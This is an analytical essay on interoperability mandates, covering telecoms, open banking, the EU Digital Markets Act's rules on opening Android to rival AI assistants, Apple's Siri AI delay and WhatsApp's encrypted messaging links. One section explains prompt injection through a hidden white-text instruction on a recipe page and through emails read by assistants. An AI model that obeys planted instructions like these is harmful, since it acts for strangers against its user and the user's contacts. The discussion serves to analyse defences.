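Hong Kong adopted number portability in 1999, and the reform favoured larger networks. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, trace this to call pricing. Companies charged less per minute for calls within their own network than for calls to another, so customers who were free to switch could save money by joining a big network. People could already call each other across networks, but the surcharge preserved part of the network effect. A rule that requires rivals to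 connect may therefore achieve little unless it also covers the price and quality of the connection.

A company can respond to the threat of losing customers by improving its offer, so changes in market share do not show the full effect of number portability. Chen, Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that average prices in the United States fell significantly after portability arrived in 2003, and that larger companies made deeper cuts. Prices need not fall everywhere, because some companies sell cheap basic plans in the hope of moving customers on to expensive ones later, and easier switching gives them less reason to do so. Portability also does not guarantee a competitive market. Four years after it began in the Philippines, the Philippine Competition Commission's *Competition Impact Assessment of the Mobile Number Portability Act* (2026) still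 described the country's telecom industry as highly concentrated.

The evidence from banking is thinner. Britain's competition authority found in a 2014 study that new banks struggled to win customers, who rarely switched. It later made the nine largest banks adopt common technical standards that let other firms read a customer's account data or start a payment with the customer's consent. Kirkwood says that this "open banking" scheme reduced concentration in the sector, but gives no market shares. Concentration may not be the right test anyway, since a customer can connect a budgeting app to her account without moving her money.

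Under open banking, a regulator (the Financial Conduct Authority) must accredit a firm before it can connect to the banks. After that, the banks cannot reject the firm's data requests on privacy or security grounds. The scheme therefore kept central control over admission but gave it to the regulator instead of the banks, which had a motive to abuse it.

Masnick points out that Outlook, Yahoo Mail and smaller email services survive alongside Gmail. This is good evidence that rivals can enter the market and stay there, but not that the market is unconcentrated.

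### When people already use several services

Many economists doubt that large platforms need compulsory interoperability, because people can use several services at once (multi-homing). If nearly all of a user's friends are also on a second app, she already loses little by deleting the first. *Mandated interoperability in digital markets*, a discussion paper from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, argues that easy multi-homing may keep a market open to challengers without a mandate, and that a mandate might lock in immature technology.

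Interoperability can even weaken this source of competition. If people can reach everyone from the most popular app, they have less reason to install a second one, and a challenger finds it harder to get noticed. Kirkwood, who favours mandates, concedes this. CERRE says that horizontal interoperability also limits how far services can innovate and differ from one another, and Bourreau and Krämer expect extending the EU's messaging duty to social networks to have only a limited effect on competition.

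The International Center for Law & Economics' *Network Effects and Interoperability* cites the rise of TikTok and Discord as evidence that network effects do less to keep people on a platform than regulators assume. TikTok is a weak example because, as Kirkwood notes, people mainly use it to watch videos that it recommends, whereas they use Facebook mainly to keep up with friends. A new service can entertain someone whose friends don't use it, but it can't put her in touch with them. Discord is a better example because it is a messaging service.

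The economists' reply is strongest for free apps that take a minute to install. It is weaker when a second account is expensive or inconvenient, as with a phone contract, or when the user can't persuade her friends to open one. A mandate is more useful in those cases, but it still has to specify which functions it covers and who pays for them.

### Why control gathers again

Open protocols dominated the early internet, and platforms displaced many of them. Masnick compares Usenet, whose discussion forums were carried by many separately run servers, with Reddit, whose similar forums belong to one company. Changing Usenet's protocol required agreement among many different parties, while Reddit's engineers can change whatever they like. Usenet also confused beginners, and running a Usenet server was never very profitable. Deja News, which made Usenet's archives searchable, tried several business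 models before its search service shut down and Google bought the company in 2001.

Masnick also thinks that a single owner can make the parts of a service work together faster. Users like these advantages, so control can return to a few companies without any of them behaving badly. An open protocol removes the network effect, which is one cause of concentration, but not the benefits of a single budget and engineering team. Decentralised social networks and the hosting of open-weight models face similar pressures.

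Some companies also open their systems while they are growing and close them later. Kirkwood writes that Facebook invited outside developers to build apps for it in 2007, when MySpace was restricting such developers. Facebook later banned apps that replicated its own functions, and kept the ban until 2018. Developers who accept such an invitation help to build the network, which later makes it profitable for the company to shut them out.

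Masnick suggests paying for protocols, without handing them to a company, by issuing digital tokens that gain value as more people use the protocol. He calls much of this speculative, and the tokens could create new centres of control. Liu and colleagues found with Uniswap that a few large token holders can have the power to change a protocol even when trading in the tokens is widely spread.

### Harm to people who cannot leave

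The threat that users will leave protects them only from harm they notice and mind. Suppose a social network's members enjoy organising harassment campaigns against people who aren't members. The members suffer zero harm, which is below both the limit of 45 and the limit of 9, so they have no reason to leave. Their victims never joined, so they can't leave. Likewise, an AI model that writes convincing scam messages may suit the person using it.

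Easier switching can make this problem worse. When one provider refuses to help scammers, they move to another that will, and easy switching lets them do so immediately. Masnick considers the related worry that criminal communities would form on open protocols. He replies that they already exist on the dark web, where the police deal with them, and that open systems would let civil-society groups and police forces run software to watch for them. That may be an adequate answer for crimes that courts can punish or remedy afterwards, but not for harms so large that they have to be prevented.

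### Ten holders instead of one

Unlike exit, decentralisation can ensure that nobody is able to commit certain abuses alone. Suppose that *n* parties hold some capability and each will independently misuse it with probability *p*. The chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. With ten holders and a *p* of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all of them do is 10⁻²⁰.

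Whether decentralisation protects against an abuse depends on how many holders the abuse requires. A government that wants to stop a journalist from sending any email must persuade every provider to refuse her, so ten independent providers protect her very well. But if ten laboratories hold the recipe for a dangerous virus, any one of them can release it. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single, equally trustworthy laboratory. Ten laboratories would be as safe as one only if the single laboratory were nearly ten times as likely to misuse the recipe as each of the ten. That could happen if it faced less scrutiny, but a single laboratory might also be able to afford better guards.

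The risk also depends on whether each holder has a share of something or a full copy of it. If ten hospitals each keep a tenth of a country's medical records, a leak is more likely than from one national database, but each leak exposes a tenth as many people. The expected number of exposed records is the same, and a leak of all the records becomes extremely unlikely. If all ten hospitals keep the complete set, any one leak exposes everyone's records.

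### When nobody means any harm

A holder can also do damage by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants the common good and any member can take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The unilateralist's curse is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates the value of a harmful action and takes it.

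Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. A large group's average opinion tends to be more accurate than a small group's, but here the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin did so, thinking that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

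Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members share their information, demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or agree on who decides. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the bias, because only one person's error would then count. This supports having a central decision-maker, even one who isn't unusually wise. But a majority vote also works well, and it protects the group from one person's prejudices. American microbiologists also decided collectively in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers. They resumed under guidelines set at the Asilomar conference in 1975. This kind of voluntary restraint fails if even one capable party refuses to take part.

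The curse also works in reverse when every member has a veto. Suppose ten operators must all consent before anyone can suspend a dangerous system, and each has the same 16 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a justified suspension. The chance that at least one blocks it is about 82 per cent. Requiring unanimity protects very well against abusive suspensions but can make necessary ones nearly impossible.

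Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what we now regard as progress began with defiance. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was a useful correction. Neither answer settles how much defiance is desirable today. But one mistaken person could do more damage by releasing a dangerous virus than Ellsberg could have done with his leak, and the case for requiring agreement gets stronger as the potential damage grows.

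### When the holders fail together

All these calculations assume that the holders fail independently, but often they don't. Ten operators may run the same software, answer to the same government or rely on the same supplier. In every case in the table below, each of ten holders has a 1 per cent chance of misusing or losing control of a capability. The cases differ in how much of that risk comes from a common cause that makes all ten fail at once.

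| Holders that must fail for harm to occur | No common cause | A tenth of the risk is common | All of the risk is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| At least six | about 1 in 5 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| All ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

If all of the risk is common, the ten behave like a single holder. The middle column is more worrying, because a small common risk barely reduces the chance that at least one holder fails but removes most of the protection against all of them failing together. Correlated errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, because fewer people stray far from the general opinion, but they make a majority vote less reliable, since the voters may all be wrong for the same reason.

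Masnick describes how one serious flaw left organisations with separate owners, staff and servers vulnerable at the same time. In 2014, researchers found the flaw, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, free security software that a large part of the internet relied on. One full-time worker and a loose group of volunteers maintained OpenSSL.

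## Android and iOS: opening phones to rival AI assistants

Almost every smartphone runs Google's Android or Apple's iOS, so those two companies largely decide what other firms' software can do on a phone. Each also makes an AI assistant. On Android, Google's Gemini can wake when the user speaks, read what is on the screen and order dinner through a delivery app. Users can install a rival such as ChatGPT or Claude, but Android keeps many of these abilities almost exclusively for Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026).

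The Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has ordered Google to give rivals the same access. Google and Apple object that this would weaken the protections on people's phones. An assistant with so much access can do serious damage if its maker is careless or dishonest, or if somebody tricks it. But both companies also gain if rival assistants stay weak, so safety controls they run could protect Gemini and Siri from competition as well as protecting the public.

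### The duty to share and its exception

Competition authorities traditionally build a case against a company after it has misbehaved. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that this can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Digital Markets Act instead places duties on the largest gatekeepers in advance. The Commission designated Android under the Act in September 2023, and Google has had to comply fully since March 2024.

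Article 6(7) is the part of the Act that matters for assistants. It requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its operating system controls and its own services use. For example, if Gemini can listen for its name while the screen is off, a rival assistant must be able to do the same.

As an exception, the article also lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features, but the gatekeeper must justify them. A ban on every rival assistant would presumably fail this test if a simple confirmation screen dealt with the same danger.

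What a gatekeeper can keep out depends on the meaning of "integrity". In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. According to the legal commentary *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), the Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy in that decision because legislators had considered and rejected a defence based on cybersecurity or data protection. On that reading, a gatekeeper could keep out a product that corrupts the operating system, but probably not one that leaves the phone working and mishandles its owner's messages. The mishandling would fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

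This distinction is hard to maintain for an AI assistant. If a stranger tricks the assistant into changing the phone's settings and forwarding private messages, the attack damages integrity, security and privacy at once.

The Commission can spell out what the duty requires of a particular company through specification proceedings, which last up to six months. Within the first three months, it sends the gatekeeper draft measures and invites comments from everyone else (European Commission, *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, 2026). The final decision is binding, but the Commission can fine a gatekeeper for breaking the Act only in separate proceedings. Fines can reach 10 per cent of the gatekeeper's global annual revenue, or 20 per cent for repeated infringements. The Commission opened the Google case on 27 January 2026, issued its draft measures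 on 27 April and adopted the decision on 16 July.

### What Google has to open

The decision covers eleven Android features, which the Commission sorts into four groups. Some involve on-device models, which are AI models that run on the phone itself rather than on a company's servers.

| Group | Features | What a rival assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | A long press on the home button or navigation handle; detection of a spoken wake word | Respond to its own name while the user is driving |
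| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence; live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Show the user her flight number when her partner asks about it in a message |
| Actions | Tasks that apps make available; screen automation; control of system settings | Order everything on a shopping list from the local supermarket |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | Recognise speech without an internet connection |

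Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features, apparently because it lists integration with Google's own apps separately. It describes the groups as stages in a loop in which the user calls the assistant, and the assistant finds out what is going on and acts, with enough computing resources to do all this quickly. A gap at any stage would make fair competition unrealistic. For example, a rival that can read the shopping list but can't open the supermarket's app is a worse assistant than Gemini, however capable its model is.

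An assistant can use other apps in two ways. In the first, an app's developer makes particular tasks available, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting, and the assistant asks the app to carry them out. In the second, called screen automation, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and imitates a person using it, while the user does something else. Screen automation is more flexible because it isn't limited to tasks the developer has made available, but it is also harder to supervise, because the assistant may be able to press any button that the user could. The Commission requires the user's consent for screen automation, but its summary doesn't mention the app developer's consent. Website owners have a similar problem with AI agents.

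Google has to give rivals all eleven features for free, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. It can't require the user to make a rival her default assistant before the rival gets access, or make her go through unnecessary settings. If Google improves a feature, rivals must get the improvement at the same time as Google's own services. The user decides which assistants to install and which features each may use.

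Google must build most of this into Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. A user could then call one assistant for translation and another for shopping.

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that the April draft would weaken incentives to innovate and impose public utility regulation on Google. Apple (2026), in its comments on the draft, complained that rivals would get free use of models that cost billions of dollars to develop. The duty to share improvements immediately reduces what Google can gain from inventing them. Google keeps other advantages, though, because manufacturers may still install Gemini on new phones and make it the default. ITIF's comparison with a public utility is also a weaker objection if Allen and colleagues are right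 that a regulated monopoly can leave people freer than unregulated competition does.

### Prompt injection

The main technical worry about assistants is an attack that needs no access to the phone. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for leek soup. The page's author has hidden an instruction for AI systems, in white text on the white background, to end every summary with a joke about turnips, so the assistant adds one to her summary.

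This is prompt injection, in which text planted in content that an AI system reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one long piece of text. The model has learned to follow instructions but has no completely reliable way to tell whose they are. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to catch them, but neither method stops every attack.

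The more an assistant is permitted to do, the more harm each successful attack can cause. Suppose equally skilled attackers succeed once in every hundred attempts, whatever the assistant's permissions. A hundred attempts would produce one bad reply from an assistant that can only chat, or one unwanted order from an assistant that can shop. If the assistant can read and send messages, they may expose one private conversation to a stranger.

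Broad access can also give attackers more chances. A simple chat assistant reads only what its user gives it, but one with context-aware intelligence can be active all the time and make suggestions unprompted, so it may read messages as they arrive. An attacker could then reach it just by sending the user an email.

The Commission relies partly on consent for protection, but Apple argues that consent is too weak. It cites a survey by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people decided what data AI agents could use. Ninety per cent gave more access than was appropriate. When an agent wrongly described unnecessary data as required, 78 per cent agreed to share it. Apple has an interest in this conclusion, but the results suggest that many people would approve whatever an assistant requested.

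Consent would have another weakness even if everyone read the screens carefully. A user who agrees to trust her assistant has not agreed to trust whoever wrote the soup recipe. A hijacked assistant could also forward her friends' messages or use her account to deceive them, though they have not agreed to anything. Apple compares relying on the user's consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes. Her friends can't protect themselves by switching assistants, just as victims of a harassment campaign on a network they never joined can't protect themselves by leaving it.

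### Who decides which assistants are safe

According to Apple, the April draft reduced the integrity exception to user consent. Google could have apps vetted only by an independent third party that applied the same rules to every developer, including Google. Apple said this "removes the referee from the pitch", because the maker of the operating system understands it best and has to answer for its failures. Apple also complained that Google could not exclude a company it knew to be misbehaving.

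The final decision moves towards Apple's position by letting Google restrict five of the eleven features to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. These five features are central access to app data, context-aware intelligence, the tasks that apps make available, screen automation and control of system settings. Google may not set further commercial conditions, such as demanding a share of a rival's revenue.

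The five include every feature for acting on the phone, but not live data from the microphone, camera and screen. An uncertified assistant can therefore receive that data if the user consents. This division makes some sense as a defence against prompt injection, because an attacker gains less by hijacking an assistant that can listen but can't operate other apps. It does much less to stop a dishonest developer who wants to eavesdrop.

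Google has to publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027, so that other companies and the Commission can comment, and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day. Google and independent third parties will handle certification, and an applicant must get a result within four weeks. A rival that applies on the first day should have its result by the end of May, about two months before Google's deadline for opening the features.

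Wolters Kluwer describes some of the criteria. The assistant has to reason well enough to work out what a user wants and act on it independently. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that takes actions by itself. These would include prompt injection. Its developer has to track newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing how well the assistant resists attack. The requirement to reason well seems out of place in a safety test, since a simple assistant may be safer than a clever one. Services that aren't AI assistants can apply through a separate process.

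Google approves the independent certifiers and can revoke any certificate. Developers can appeal to a body that Google appoints. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision sets no clear standard for this evidence, and that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms. A false alarm about a rival would hurt the rival much more than Google, because users whose assistant stops working for a week will probably try the one that came with their phone.

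The Commission had refused to give a gatekeeper this much discretion in its 2025 Apple decision. It held that a gatekeeper cannot choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), or exclude companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify a judgement about trust. A Wolters Kluwer commentary argues that testing whether a developer is reputable contradicts that decision, because such a test is largely about trust. It suggests that the more likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices.

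That difference seems real, because a sentence in an email can change what an assistant does, whereas text has little effect on how headphones work. This is a good reason to test assistants before they get access, but not a reason to put a competitor in charge of the tests. Britain's open banking scheme avoids the problem by leaving accreditation to the regulator instead of the banks.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether Google is complying. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* notes that the Apple decision set explicit figures for the delay and capacity of a wireless connection, while the April draft for Google had fewer measurable standards. The final decision then replaced several requirements to provide an API with broader duties to provide equivalent functions. A rival can call an API to check that it behaves as documented, but showing that its assistant gets access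 as good as Gemini's requires comparing the two across many tasks. Google also has to publish fewer progress reports than the draft required, so rivals will have less information to support complaints and the Commission will have to find more of the problems itself.

### Google's appeal

Despite these concessions, Google appealed on 28 September 2026, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). The case is before the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, and also covers a separate order to share search data with rivals. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

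Punto Informatico's *Interoperabilità Android e chatbot in UE* reports that Google wants the court to annul both decisions and had already warned that assistants might reveal sensitive information about their users. A Commission spokesperson replied that the decisions took careful account of integrity and security, and that the Commission would defend them. An appeal to the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google still has to prepare for August 2027 unless the court intervenes.

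Bethell names no particular protection, so the statement is hard to assess. Apple's comments on the draft are more specific. Phones normally keep each app in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it can't reach other apps' data. The sandbox protects a banking app much less if an assistant has permission to operate that app. Similarly, encryption can't hide data from a program that has permission to read it.

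Apple wrote this before the Commission added certification, but certification answers only part of it. Careful certification can keep out dishonest developers and badly built assistants, but it doesn't reduce what an approved assistant can do if it is hijacked. To reduce that, the operating system has to limit each action as it happens, as Apple proposes to do on its own phones.

### Why Europeans can't use Siri AI on their iPhones

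Article 6(7) also applies to Apple, although the Google decision does not. On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a version of its assistant that can understand what is on the screen and act in other apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), the company said it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's new software. Apple Watches there would also lack it, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. EU users would still get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

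Apple says that, under the Commission's interpretation of the Act, launching Siri AI would require the company to give any other assistant direct access to users' private data and control of their apps from the first day. Apple does not claim that Siri AI itself is too dangerous for Europeans, who can run it on their Macs.

Its alternative is the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between the rival assistant and the rest of the phone. Apple had outlined a design of this kind in its comments on the Google case. Suppose a user asks a rival assistant to text her flight number to her sister. Under the April draft, the assistant could have searched the user's data and operated the messaging app directly. Under the alternative, the assistant would pass the request to the agent in ordinary language. The agent, which is part of the operating system, would check the request, find the flight number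 in her emails and send the text. It could withhold the rest of her emails from the rival and ask her to confirm the message before sending it.

This would limit the damage from some attacks. If a hidden instruction told the rival assistant to collect every email about money, the agent could refuse or check with the user. It would not solve prompt injection altogether, because a hijacked assistant could still make a request that looks ordinary. Apple also describes the agent as an AI system, so if it reads emails to find the flight number, someone could plant instructions for it in an email.

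An intermediary also gives Apple considerable power over competition. Every sensitive request from a rival would pass through Apple's software, which would interpret it and determine how much information to return. If the agent were slow or failed to understand an unusual request, users might blame the rival. Apple says that other assistants would get the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. That promise would be easier to check if Siri AI had to use the same agent, but Apple's announcement does not specify whether it would.

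Apple also wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the new arrangement over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal it made. The plan amounted to a temporary exemption from equal access, but its effects could have lasted much longer. Stanger's argument about portability implies that people who had used Siri AI for those 18 months would have had more to lose by switching.

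According to Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes*, the Commission says that the Act does not prevent new products from entering the EU and that Apple itself decided to withhold Siri AI. This is compatible with Apple's account, because the Act allows the launch but attaches a condition that Apple is unwilling to meet. Whether Apple's refusal is reasonable depends on how dangerous that condition is and whether there is a safer way to meet it.

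Some observers doubt that safety is Apple's main reason for delaying Siri AI in the EU. smartmania.cz's *Na Siri AI si uživatelé v Evropě počkají nekonečně dlouho* quotes Mark Gurman, a journalist known for his reporting on Apple, who says the company is using the delay to turn frustrated customers against European regulation. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Siri AI wasn't finished. Neither article offers documents that would settle the matter, and Apple could have a real safety concern that also suits its business.

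Talks have continued without a public agreement. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held a video call on 30 June 2026. In early November, mobiFlip reported second-hand that there was optimism about the talks and guessed that Siri AI would arrive in spring 2027. Apple announced partnerships with news publishers on 30 November, according to Playtech.ro's *Apple bate palma cu agențiile de presă pentru a îmbunătăți Siri Ai* (2026). Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU then, and Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* reports that Apple had given no release date.

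Apple has opened Siri AI to other companies in a more limited way. A test version of iOS 27.3 lets all app developers connect their apps to it, so a user can, for example, ask Siri AI to book a table through a restaurant app. As *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* points out, this lets Apple's assistant use other companies' apps but does not give other companies' assistants access to iOS.

### Whose assistant is dangerous?

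Prompt injection threatens any assistant that reads strangers' text and can act on it, including Gemini and Siri AI. If a hidden instruction in an email can make a well-designed rival send a message, it may also work on Gemini. Google and Apple can't consistently argue that a feature is too dangerous for any rival, however carefully tested, while giving it to their own assistants with no extra protection.

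Other risks do depend on who makes the assistant. Under an open system, a criminal could publish a fake assistant to collect passwords, and an honest start-up might have nobody working full-time on security. Apple argues that operating-system makers have a stronger incentive than app developers to look after users. It cites a 2023 Mozilla study, which found discrepancies between the privacy policies and data-safety labels of about 80 per cent of the popular Google Play apps it examined. The finding is a good reason not to rely on developers' own accounts of what their apps do with data. But those labels appeared in a store run by Google, so there is also reason to doubt that a platform owner's supervision is enough.

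Opening access may also increase the number of assistants with broad powers on a single phone. If attackers had a 2 per cent chance each year of hijacking any one assistant, and the attacks succeeded or failed independently, a user with three assistants would face an annual risk of about 5.9 per cent that at least one was hijacked. A user who replaced Gemini with an equally secure rival would still face a 2 per cent risk. The extra risk therefore comes mainly from using several assistants at once, which the Commission expressly wants to make possible.

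Using a wider range of assistants across phones could limit the damage from a single flaw. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices. If all of them relied on Gemini, an attack that worked on one phone might work on most of the others, much as Heartbleed exposed many organisations at once. Rivals built on different models would reduce this shared risk, but an assistant's name may not reveal which model it uses. For example, Siri AI runs partly on Google's language models, according to smartmania.cz.

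Many protections don't require anyone to judge whether a rival is trustworthy. Android could make every assistant, including Gemini, ask for confirmation before it spends money or messages someone new, and ask for permission before it opens a banking app. Such rules would protect people from a hijacked Gemini as well as a hijacked rival, and Google would have a reason to keep them convenient because they would also affect Gemini users. The April draft took the same approach to vetting by requiring that the standards also cover Google, but the Commission describes the final certification scheme only as a check on third parties.

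Apple is right that the maker of an operating system has knowledge and powers that an outside body lacks. These matter most when Google suspends an assistant to stop a spreading attack, because an hour's delay could expose thousands of people. Certification can take up to four weeks, which gives an independent body time to examine an assistant and ask Google for technical advice. The same body could review each suspension within a few days. Google could then stop a dangerous assistant quickly, but would need the body's agreement to keep a competitor off Android for long.

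## WhatsApp: linking encrypted messaging apps and admitting rival chatbots

Until late 2025, people on other messaging apps could not write to WhatsApp users. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then connected it to two small apps in Europe because EU law required it. At about the same time, Meta moved to shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, and competition authorities ordered it to readmit them.

Connecting messaging apps is technically harder than admitting rival chatbots, because WhatsApp promises that only the people in a chat can read it, and Meta can't easily keep that promise when another company makes one of the apps.

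### End-to-end encryption

A message is end-to-end encrypted if only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, so the company that carries it sees scrambled text. To scramble and unscramble messages, the two devices need a shared secret that nobody in between can work out.

In a toy version, Ana's phone picks the private number 3 and Ben's picks 7. Each phone raises 5 to the power of its private number, divides the result by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is its public key. "Mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23:

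Ana: 5³ mod 23 = 10

Ben: 5⁷ mod 23 = 17

Each phone then raises the other's public key to the power of its own private number. Ana's phone calculates 17³ mod 23 and Ben's calculates 10⁷ mod 23. Both get 14, their shared secret. Anyone could crack numbers this small by trial and error, but real apps use enormous ones. The Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp and several other apps use, also keeps changing the secret, so that someone who steals today's keys can't read last month's messages. This property is called forward secrecy.

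The weak point is that Ana's app gets Ben's public key from a directory kept by the messaging company. A dishonest company could pick its own private number, 5, and send Ana the matching public key, 20, as if it were Ben's. Ana's phone and the company would then share the secret 19. If the company did the same to Ben, it could read every message and pass it on. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (Blessing and Anderson, 2023), a security analysis of linked messaging, calls this reliance on the company a major weakness. Users can check each other's keys in person, but rarely do. If Ana and Ben use apps from different companies, they may have to trust both directories.

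Encryption also leaves metadata visible, such as who writes to whom and when. That is bad for privacy but useful for catching spammers.

### What Article 7 requires

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires a designated messaging service to connect its basic functions, free of charge and within three months, to those of any provider in the EU that makes a reasonable request. The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* sets out the duty's stages. WhatsApp had to offer messages and files between two people by 7 March 2024 and in groups by 7 September 2025, and it must add voice and video calls by 7 September 2027. Messenger, Meta's other designated service, had six more months for the first stage.

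Rivals don't have to connect, but if they do, the connection must preserve the level of security, including end-to-end encryption, that the gatekeeper gives its own users. The Swiss app Threema lacked forward secrecy in its end-to-end encryption until recently, and it identifies people by a random code instead of a phone number. Blessing and Anderson point out that the rule leaves unclear whether WhatsApp could have refused to connect to Threema for either reason. If WhatsApp is allowed to require outside proof of identity, small apps might stop offering anonymous accounts, which dissidents and victims of domestic abuse may need.

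Well-encrypted apps can handle a change of keys differently. If Ben reinstalls Signal, his phone creates new keys, and Signal discards messages that people sent him after the change but before their apps knew about it. WhatsApp delivers such messages once he is back online. Signal's approach protects better against an impostor with new keys, while WhatsApp's loses fewer messages. Blessing and Anderson consider both legitimate, but a linked service has to pick one.

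### A message from WhatsApp to another app

Suppose Ana uses WhatsApp and Ben uses Balsio, one of the two apps now connected to it. Meta (2024) published the standard design on its engineering blog:

1. Ana and Ben both turn on the connection. Ben keeps his Balsio username or number, and WhatsApp also assigns him an internal identifier. Balsio signs a digital token to prove that the account is his, and WhatsApp checks the signature.
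2. Ana's phone obtains Ben's public key and uses it to set up a shared secret.
3. Her phone encrypts the message with the Signal Protocol and packages it in WhatsApp's format.
4. WhatsApp's server sends the package straight to Ben's app, which keeps a connection open to Meta. Balsio's server helps with logins and notifications.
5. Ben's phone decrypts the message. If he replies with a photo, Balsio's server stores the encrypted file and Ana's phone downloads it through a Meta server.

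If everybody follows the rules, neither company's servers can read the text. Meta can see that Ana and Ben are in touch, along with technical details of Ben's connection, even if he chose Balsio to avoid Meta. Balsio's servers need less information. But Balsio makes the app on Ben's phone, which has to decrypt the message to show it to him, and a dishonest company could design its app to send back a copy.

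Meta says it therefore "cannot make the same promise" about these chats as about its own, where it controls both apps. That is fair. WhatsApp can't stop Ben from showing Ana's messages to somebody else either, but a bad app could expose all its users' messages at once, without their knowledge.

### Other ways to connect

Meta prefers rivals to use the Signal Protocol, but it will accept a compatible protocol if they can show it is equally secure. It argues that rivals can enter cheaply by connecting their apps directly to WhatsApp's servers, since they can use its existing infrastructure. This argument is more persuasive for a start-up than for an established service, which would have to maintain a second system alongside its own.

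Meta has also described a version in which a rival puts its own server, called a proxy, between its app and WhatsApp. The rival could then keep its existing system for communicating with its app. Meta would lose the connection details it uses to spot spam and scams, so it would impose extra requirements. The proxy would also have access to the metadata of every linked chat, so that metadata could leak from the proxy too.

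Under a common standard, no single company would control the rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, has published one, Messaging Layer Security (MLS), to make encrypted group chats more efficient. Another working group began in February 2023 to settle how users of different services find each other and what format their messages take. New America's *We Don't Have to Sacrifice Encryption to Achieve Messaging Interoperability* argues that engineers have built the internet this way since its earliest days.

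However, MLS does not cover how companies store and hand out public keys, so it does not solve the false directory problem. Established apps would also have to rebuild their systems or run two protocols. Moxie Marlinspike, who helped create the Signal Protocol, argues, much as Masnick does about Reddit and Usenet, that centralised services improve faster.

The third option is a bridge, which decrypts a message from one service and re-encrypts it for another. If the bridge is on a server, whoever runs it can read every message that passes through it. Developers have largely dismissed that design because it breaks end-to-end encryption. If the bridge is on the recipient's phone, the message is never decrypted on a server, but each pair of services needs its own link. Connecting ten services to one another would take 45 links, and each adds code that could contain a security flaw. With a common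 standard, each of the ten could build just one connection.

| Design | Spam control | Abuse reports | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's app connects to WhatsApp's servers | WhatsApp keeps most of its usual signals | WhatsApp can block the sender but can't close the rival's account | Rival's app with the text, Meta with metadata |
| Common standard | Companies may each see only part of the pattern | They need an agreed way to pass on reports | Both apps and key directories |
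| Bridge on a phone | The host can cut off a whole service | They need an agreed way to pass on reports | Both apps and the bridge |
| Bridge on a server | The operator can scan the text | The operator can check what someone wrote | The operator with everything |

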